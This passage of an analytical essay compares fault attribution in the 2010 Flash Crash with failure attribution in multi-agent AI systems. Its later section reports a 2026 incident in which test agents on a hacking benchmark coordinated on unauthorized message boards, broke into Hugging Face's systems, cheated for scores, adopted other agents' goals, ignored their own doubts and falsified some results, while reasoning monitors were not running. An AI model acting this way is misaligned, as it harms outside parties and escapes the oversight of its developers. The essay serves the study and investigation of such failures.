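The shares also depend on how one counts the factors. Suppose the book was thin only because bad news and late data coincided, and either alone would have left it as deep as usual. Counting these two causes separately makes four factors. The two behind the thin book get 2.08 points each, or 4.17 together, while the fund's share drops to 3.08 and the fast traders' to 1.75. A defense lawyer could therefore lower a client's share just by describing the background in more detail, even though nothing about the market or the fund's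 behavior has changed.

A more basic obstacle to applying the calculation to the real crash is that it requires the size of the fall under every combination of factors, and only one combination occurred on 6 May.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Three standards of fault cover most of the argument about 6 May. People intend a result if they act in order to bring it about. They are reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. They are negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in their place, whether or not they noticed the risk. Each standard applies to a particular result, so someone can intend to deceive a few traders and be only negligent about a crash, or not at fault for it at all.

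| Suspect | Most serious fault that the public evidence supports | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | Arguably negligence in choosing its program | Brought no charges |
| High-frequency traders | None shown | Brought no charges for their trading in the crash |
| Firms that paused | None, since pausing was prudent | Brought no charges |
| Sarao | Intent to deceive other traders | Prosecuted and sued him |
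| The NYSE, for late data | Arguably negligence | Penalized it in 2012 over unequal access to data |

Negligence is the most serious reasonable accusation against the fund. It had previously used programs that took account of price and time, so it knew they existed. Markets were already under stress, and a price limit would have had little downside. On the other hand, volume-based programs were in ordinary use, and the exchange defended the sale. A court would also ask to whom the fund owed a duty of care. It clearly owed one to its own investors, who bore the cost of selling near the bottom, but a seller in an open market does not normally owe one to strangers who sell later at a worse price. Showing recklessness would require evidence that someone at the fund realized the program might run out of buyers and let it continue, and no such evidence has become public.

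The case against the fast traders is weaker still. Each firm was selling its own contracts, as it did every day, and no rule required it to buy. No firm could see how many contracts the others held or how its own sales affected the fund's program. But after regulators and economists described hot-potato trading in print, a firm that designed its programs without considering it could no longer claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

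In September 2012 the NYSE agreed to pay a $5 million penalty for sending prices to customers of its direct feeds before sending them to the public feed. The SEC's case was about fairness between customers, and the SEC did not find that the exchange had caused the crash.

### What Sarao was charged with and what he admitted

Sarao's intent to deceive is unusually well documented. In January 2009, according to the indictment, he told a programmer that they needed to make a new function workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". A month later he asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because other traders might otherwise notice the pattern, "rendering my spoofing pointless". In May 2014 he told the British regulator that he rarely placed orders that moved with the market, although he had placed nearly 20,000 such orders by then.

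None of this suggests that he wanted or expected a crash. His method depended on small, repeated price moves and on always being able to buy back what he had sold. Aldrich's group, quoted by FindKnowDo, doubted that the crash was even "a foreseeable consequence" of his spoofing. If they are right, he was not reckless about causing a crash either.

The grand jury's 22 counts treat 6 May as one date among several:

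| Counts | Charge | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wire fraud | January 2009 to April 2014 | Guilty plea |
| 2 to 11 | Commodities fraud | Ten separate days, with 6 May 2010 in count 5 | Government agreed to seek dismissal |
| 12 to 21 | Price manipulation | The same ten days, with 6 May 2010 in count 15 | Government agreed to seek dismissal |
| 22 | Spoofing | 10 March 2014 | Guilty plea |

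Neither count specific to the day of the crash led to a conviction. The wire fraud count covers that day as part of a scheme that lasted more than five years. The spoofing conviction is for the morning in 2014 when the price rose.

Sarao made two admissions about 6 May. In the civil case, CFTC (2016) announced, he admitted that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least twelve days, including that one. Pushing the price one tick too low would have been enough to count as successful manipulation. In the criminal case, he admitted the facts alleged in count 1, including that he contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which prosecutors described as one of several causes of the crash.

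That second admission is weak evidence about what happened in the market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* dates his extradition to 7 November 2016, and he pleaded guilty two days later. A defendant who hopes for leniency has little to gain from disputing a sentence about causation that does not affect the charge, and nobody cross-examined an expert on it.

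Sarao's plea agreement estimates a range of 78 to 97 months in prison under the federal sentencing guidelines, based mostly on his unlawful profits of at least $12.9 million. The number of victims and the sophistication of the scheme also lengthen the range, but the calculation includes nothing for the crash. The two sides noted that calculating the victims' losses might be too complex to justify prolonging the case. If prosecutors doubted that they could trace losses of a tick at a time, tracing the losses of 6 May would have been far harder.

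Sarao then helped the government identify other market cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors asked the judge not to send him back to prison, citing his "extraordinary cooperation".

### Many hands and a crumple zone

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little control over what happened. He also rejected blaming everybody equally, because that ignores large differences in what people did and knew.

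The problem is worse in a market than in a government department, which at least has a head and keeps records of who approved what. On 6 May thousands of accounts traded E-minis with no common superior, and most of the people behind them did not know that the others' programs would affect their own. If we judge these people one by one, as Thompson recommends, nearly all of them bear little or no fault. Their small faults do not add up to one as serious as the crash, so this approach will disappoint people who expect a major disaster to have a comparably blameworthy culprit.

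People assigning blame for an accident may settle on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, a human operator with limited control may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where investigators and the press blamed operators who had been working with a misleading control panel.

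Sarao only partly resembles the operators Elish describes, who work inside a system that someone else built and have too little control over it. He had complete control of his program and used it to deceive people, and it was fair to blame him for that. But when he was also blamed for the crash, he, like those operators, absorbed criticism that might have gone to others, in this case the exchanges and regulators.

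The employee who chose the fund's program from a pull-down menu fits the idea better. That person made one ordinary selection in a tool that someone else had designed and that apparently gave no warning about using volume alone on such a day. But the fund's managers decided to sell 75,000 contracts that afternoon and could have watched the sale as it happened.

### Whether the system explanation excuses the people who built the market

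Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because he thought the label would excuse powerful people. One can raise the same objection to calling the Flash Crash a system accident. Some people wrote, and others approved, the rules that allowed stub quotes, 90 seconds for reporting trades and the NYSE's separate slowdowns. Exchanges earned fees from the heavy trading that followed. Saying that the system caused the crash may imply that none of these people or exchanges is responsible for it.

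The system explanation does not have to stop at the interactions, so this is not a good reason to reject it. Each interaction depends on particular rules, and whoever wrote those rules could have changed them. Tracing the interactions therefore leads back to decisions that exchanges and regulators made over many years. This gives critics of the market's designers more to criticize than blaming the fund or Sarao does, since that directs attention to what one trader did that afternoon.

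Whether the designers were at fault for a given rule depends on what they could have foreseen. The case against them is clearest for the stub quotes. Anyone could see that a bid of one cent would trade at one cent if every other bid disappeared, and in November 2010, six months after the crash, the SEC approved rules that ended such quotes. The case is nearly as strong for the lack of a common pause in share trading, since the CME already had a working safeguard for futures. The loop between the fund's volume rule and the fast traders' reselling was harder to foresee. Investigators took months to describe it, and no single exchange or agency had set both rules, so the system explanation rightly excuses the designers for it.

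Shares had no common pause, and a missing safeguard counts as a cause only if somebody should have provided it. Otherwise the list of causes would be endless, since any billionaire could have stopped the crash by buying 75,000 contracts. Whether an omission caused the crash therefore depends partly on who had a duty to act.

The objection still partly applies to the investigators. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists two sets of findings by CFTC and SEC staff, and recommendations that the agencies' joint advisory committee issued in February 2011. Regulators were describing the failure of markets they supervised, under rules they had approved. They may have been honest and still found it easier to describe a chain of events than to criticize their own earlier decisions.

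In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can look for causes without deciding who should pay. After 6 May, by contrast, the CFTC helped to write both the rules and the report on the crash, and five years later it sued the man it said had contributed to the crash.

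## Finding what went wrong when AI agents interact

AI researchers cite the Flash Crash as an early example of a failure they expect to see more often, in which automated agents interact and cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) surveys such failures among AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can search the web, run code or send messages without a person approving each action.

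Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. None of these describes the crash of 6 May well. The fund and the fast traders had different goals, but nobody expected them to cooperate, since a market depends on traders acting for themselves. Their survey's list of seven risk factors fits the crash better. It includes feedback loops and network effects, in which a minor change to some agents can dramatically change how the whole group behaves.

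The survey cites Kirilenko and colleagues' 2017 study of the E-mini to support the idea that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network. This simplifies the study, which makes no causal claim and found that high-frequency traders hardly changed their behavior as prices fell. The nearest thing to an error on 6 May was the fund's choice of a program without a price limit, and selling 75,000 contracts that quickly might have done damage even in a calm market. The crash better supports the broader claim that ordinary behavior, and not only errors, can compound. If so, an investigator who looks only for errors may not find the cause.

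### Finding the agent and the step

Most research on why groups of AI agents fail starts from an easier case than a market. One developer's agents work together on a question and get it wrong, and the developer has a complete log of what they did. Failure attribution means identifying which agent, step or interaction caused the failure. Doing this by hand is slow, so *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do it.

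In their set-up the agents take turns, and the log lists every action in order. Let *τ* be the log of a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose one agent made a mistake at some step. Now imagine a second run, *τ′*, in which that action is correct, everything before it is the same, and the later actions adjust to the change. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

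*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ′*) = 0.

This is the but-for test applied to a single step. If several mistakes pass the test, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm had assembled 126 of these systems for particular questions, and their logs had at most ten steps. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labelling procedure did not include rerunning the systems, so the labels record what the experts thought a correction would have achieved.

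Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared three ways of asking it to identify the cause of the failure. The table averages their results over the two kinds of system, with and without telling the model the right answer to the original question.

| Method | How it works | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step | 53.5 percent | 8.7 percent |
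| Step by step | The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first decisive mistake it sees | 32.1 percent | 14.2 percent |
| Binary search | The model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves it again until one step is left | 40.5 percent | 13.6 percent |
| Random guess | | 20.6 percent | 11.6 percent |

The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but the model then tended to lose track of the exact step. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step. A combined method first picked an agent by reading the whole log, then went through only that agent's steps. On Magentic-One's failures, it found the right step 12.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for the step-by-step method. However, it processed nearly nine times as much text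 as the all-at-once method.

The methods worked better across many failures than on single ones. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. That result can help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it is less useful for assigning blame for one accident.

Researchers have since improved on these methods. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a filter that looks for abnormal runs and passes the relevant parts of the log to a language model. Adding the filter to six existing methods improved their accuracy by 11.2 percent in identifying the faulty agent and 7.7 percent in identifying the faulty step. A 7.7 percent gain would raise Zhang's best step result from 14.2 percent to about 22 percent if it is measured in percentage points, but only to about 15 percent if it is relative. *Beyond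 LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) replaces the language model with a smaller network that treats the run as a graph of connected actions and looks for the faulty agents and the type of error each one made.

A language model's internal activity may also contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed a log. The classifiers could often identify the step responsible for the failure even when the model failed to name it. A method that uses this information consistently did better than asking the model directly.

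Another line of research asks what kinds of failure occur. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues had experts read the logs of several popular agent systems and sort the failures into 14 types. The study seems to have grown between versions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes five systems and 150 tasks, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes more than 1,600 logs from seven systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares found in a version with over 200 logs:

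| Group of failures | Share |
|---|---|
| Specification, such as unclear or disobeyed instructions | 41.8 percent |
| Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input | 36.9 percent |
| Checking the result | 21.3 percent |

More than a third of the failures therefore arose between agents. The first group includes cases where an agent disobeyed a clear instruction, so not all of its failures were the designers' fault. But Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because a badly organized group can fail even if its members are capable. Clearer roles and different ways of coordinating the agents did not solve the problem either.

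### When no single step is decisive

Even in small examples, a failure may not have exactly one decisive error. Suppose three agents each look up a company's profit, and the team reports whatever figure at least two of them found. If two agents read an outdated page, correcting either one fixes the answer, so both errors are decisive, and Zhang's rule assigns the failure to whichever agent went first. If all three read the outdated page, correcting one still leaves two wrong, so no error is decisive.

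That conclusion depends on what Zhang and colleagues mean when their definition says that the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". If this means that the later agents also stop making their own mistakes, the first agent's error is decisive again, but only because it came first. Under the NESS test, all three lookups would be causes, and under Shapley's method they would get equal shares. Neither result would lead an investigator to the outdated page, which explains all three errors.

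A feedback loop is even harder to diagnose, because its log may contain no mistaken step. If someone had reset the Amazon booksellers' price to $100 after 20 of the 52 rounds, the remaining 32 would have raised it back up to about $200,000. Resetting it in the last round would have produced a sensible price that evening, but the price would have started climbing again the next day. The lasting fix is to change a rule that isn't itself a step in the log, for instance by adding a price ceiling.

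*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because several causes may interact. This is better than allowing only one, but a list of labels does not show how the causes combined. An investigator could label the 6 May crash with "volume rule" and "rapid reselling" without noticing that the two reinforced each other.

The assumption also affects what the accuracy figures mean. A method scores well if it names the same step as the experts, even if the failure came from an interaction and the experts had to pick one step by convention. Higher scores may then partly reflect closer agreement with that convention.

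### Running the failure again

An investigator can avoid some of this guesswork with counterfactual replay, which means restoring the agents to the moment before a suspected step, changing one action, and letting them run again. If the developer has saved the models, their instructions and everything they had read, the agents can start from the same position, which was impossible with the traders of 6 May. Replay can also test a rule or an interaction. The investigator might remove one agent, then another, then both, and see whether the joint effect is larger than the two separate effects combined.

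Chance complicates the result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point may lead to success in one run and failure in the next. Suppose that agents fail in 60 percent of unchanged reruns and in 40 percent of reruns with one action corrected. With ten reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 10) ≈ 0.22,

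or 22 percentage points, so a difference of 20 points could easily be luck. With 100 reruns of each kind, the standard error is about 7 points and the difference is much clearer. Even then, the action did not simply cause the failure. It made failure more likely, and the original run might have failed without it.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,200 form 719,400. An investigator of a large group would therefore have to test broader changes, such as replacing the model that most of the agents use.

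Replay is even more limited when the agents dealt with outside parties. A website may have changed since the first run, and a customer will not repeat a conversation word for word. The developer can reuse the logged replies only while the agents keep asking the same questions. Once the corrected agent asks something new, the log contains no reply and the developer has to invent one. From that point, the replay is a simulation with the same weaknesses as the simulated markets.

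### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. The main accounts of who did what are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two staff from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI.

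METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model ran about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, ran most or all of the rest. The agents' roles differed a good deal:

| Role | Which agents | How much depended on them |
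|---|---|---|
| Starting the main board | One agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible | Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier |
| Organizing the early work | Chiefly a second agent with the same task | It sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active |
| Coordinating the attack | Mostly other agents | METR's analysis picked out eleven as the most important |
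| Joining the attack | About 700 agents | Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined |
| Refusing | A few agents | Their refusals did not stop the others |

Preventing the first message on the main board would probably have changed little, though an investigator looking for the earliest decisive error might choose it. Agents had already started another board, and OpenAI dates the first message of this kind to 12 May, during an earlier training run. METR found two agents that had apparently invented the same system of personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, another copy would probably have done what the main board's founder did. The attack involved hundreds of agents and might well have happened without any particular one of them.

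Even so, the agents' behavior was not reasonable. The traders' programs on 6 May mostly followed sensible rules, whereas the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found that such doubts very rarely stopped them. OpenAI blames four patterns in its models' behavior: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

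Both organizations also say the test played a large part. METR reports that ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some of them may just be very hard, but the gap between 22 and 93 percent is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they were stuck.

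The agents also misunderstood the test. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They kept going because they expected an automatic grader to check how they had found it, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The fund's sell algorithm had similarly misread heavy trading.

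OpenAI says it had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products to these tests, and was not running the programs that monitor its models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not realize what was happening. OpenAI also traces some of the behavior to training. One training run had rewarded elaborate cheating, and OpenAI believes that teaching models to work in teams had led them to communicate where they were not supposed to.

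OpenAI then ran something close to a counterfactual test, measuring how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is more direct evidence about a cause than anyone has for the Flash Crash, and it suggests that the test set-up had a large effect. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not separate their effects. OpenAI also did not name the tested model in its post. It had shut down and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and METR could not query it.

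The scope of each investigation also shaped how blame was divided. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior and whether the test had contributed to it, a question OpenAI had asked to add. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behavior in training, or the company's response. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The outside investigators could therefore say a lot about the agents and the test, but most of what the public knows about OpenAI's failings comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The CFTC and SEC had been in a similar position in 2010.

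### Records that identify the agent

METR had better records than any investigator of the Flash Crash, because its roughly 1,300 transcripts included the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. But many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR warned that these agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions or results that the agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests.

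Even the names confused METR's researchers, who first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent. Financial regulators have worked on a similar problem since 2010, and the solutions identify different things.

| Record | What it identifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The E-mini trade data that Kirilenko and colleagues used | The accounts on both sides of each completed trade | Cancelled orders, and which program in an account sent an order |
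| Germany's tagging rule | Orders that an algorithm generated, and which algorithm it was | Why the algorithm sent the order |
| The US Consolidated Audit Trail | The customer behind each order in shares and listed options, and what happened to the order | Futures such as the E-mini, and the program's reasons |
| Agent identifiers and logs | The agent, its actions and ideally the person or company it works for | Whatever happens outside the systems that keep the log |

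Germany introduced its tagging rule in the High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013. In a case like Sarao's, tags would distinguish the orders his layering program placed from those he placed by hand, while an account-level record would put them all under one name. The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012 so that regulators could follow an order from one trading venue to another. The audit trail would help them identify which firms withdrew their bids for shares on a day like 6 May, but it would not show the fund's sale in Chicago.

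*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and other researchers, proposed comparable records for AI agents. It suggested identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, logs of what agents do, and real-time monitoring. A useful identifier would probably have to cover the model, the particular copy of it and the person or company responsible. Knowing only the model would not have helped METR's researchers much, because about 95 percent of the agents used the same one.

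The agents on the message board ran into this problem. They chose their own names, and on 13 July one of them reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then started to sign their messages cryptographically so others could check whether two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only who sent an instruction, so agents would still need to check whether the sender had the right to give it.

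### Shared models, persuasive messages and separate owners

The trading programs of 2010 came from many firms that kept their methods secret, whereas today's agents may all run on a few models. Hammond and colleagues list this uniformity as a source of correlated failures, because copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Johnson and colleagues' crowding model of fast trading makes a similar prediction for cases where many programs choose among few strategies. For an investigator, the shared model may matter more than any individual agent. It is also easier to repair than the trading programs were, because a developer can retrain one model but could never have rewritten every firm's code.

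Trading programs affect each other through orders and prices, whereas AI agents can also argue, promise and give commands. OpenAI describes an agent that had concluded it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Investigators of such a case have to ask which agent persuaded the other, as they would if the agents were people.

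METR's data give a rough idea of how much persuasion mattered. METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 were looking for information about the grader or access to it. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The categories overlap, and METR did not check them carefully. Still, most agents seem to have joined because they had the same problem, and orders from a few leaders seem to have mattered less.

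All the agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to OpenAI, so one company held nearly all the records. Agents that work for different people may keep their instructions and memory private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies such agents and compares their failures with Cemri's 14 types, which come from agents that share a workspace. Three of Cemri's types, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, do not arise when each agent keeps its own history. Some of the failures in the 2026 paper, including one it calls "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in Cemri's list, so an investigator who relied on that list could miss them. These failures, which occur only between agents with different owners, are also the hardest to replay, because no single owner can restore the other agents to their earlier state.

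### Who should answer for the damage

Hammond and colleagues want more research on legal liability for harm that no single AI system caused. One option is to make deployers, the people or companies that put agents to work, pay for the damage their agents do, whether or not they were careless. Deployers choose an agent's task and what it may access, profit from its work and can switch it off. Under this rule, a victim would not need to prove which step was decisive. Deployers would also have a reason to keep good logs, since they could use them to show that somebody else's agent was responsible.

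Deployer liability works less well when the damage comes from agents interacting. Suppose 50 companies use purchasing agents on the same online marketplace. Each agent orders extra stock when delivery times lengthen, and the extra orders lengthen delivery times further, until the companies' customers lose $5 million. Each company could limit its own agent for $20,000, or $1 million in total. But one company limiting its own agent would hardly slow the loop, and no company can see how the other agents behave. The marketplace can see all the orders and could cap them for $200,000.

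The case for placing duties on whoever runs the shared environment is that the operator can keep a common record and stop all the agents at once, as the CME did when it paused trading in the E-mini. Strict liability for deployers might make matters worse if each withdrew its agent at the first sign of trouble, as cautious trading firms withdrew from the market on 6 May.

But operators see only part of what happens. The marketplace's operator would not know if a company had told its agent to buy everything in stock, or if an agent was ignoring its instructions. The company is better placed to prevent both. An operator may also defend its own rules after an accident, as CME Group did in 2010. Some environments, such as a group of agents that email one another, have no operator. Others have an operator who does not know that agents are meeting there. The message board in the Hugging Face incident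 was inside a service that OpenAI used to distribute software packages, and nobody had set up that service for agents to communicate.

A sensible division of responsibility would hold deployers responsible for agents that exceed their instructions or permissions, and operators responsible for missing limits, halts and records that only they could provide. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would be responsible on both counts, because it had trained the models, started the agents and run the service where they met. The division would matter much more if the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 customers. Each customer could have pointed out that its agent had posted, on average, about 60 of the 70,000 messages and files, and only the operator could have read the rest.
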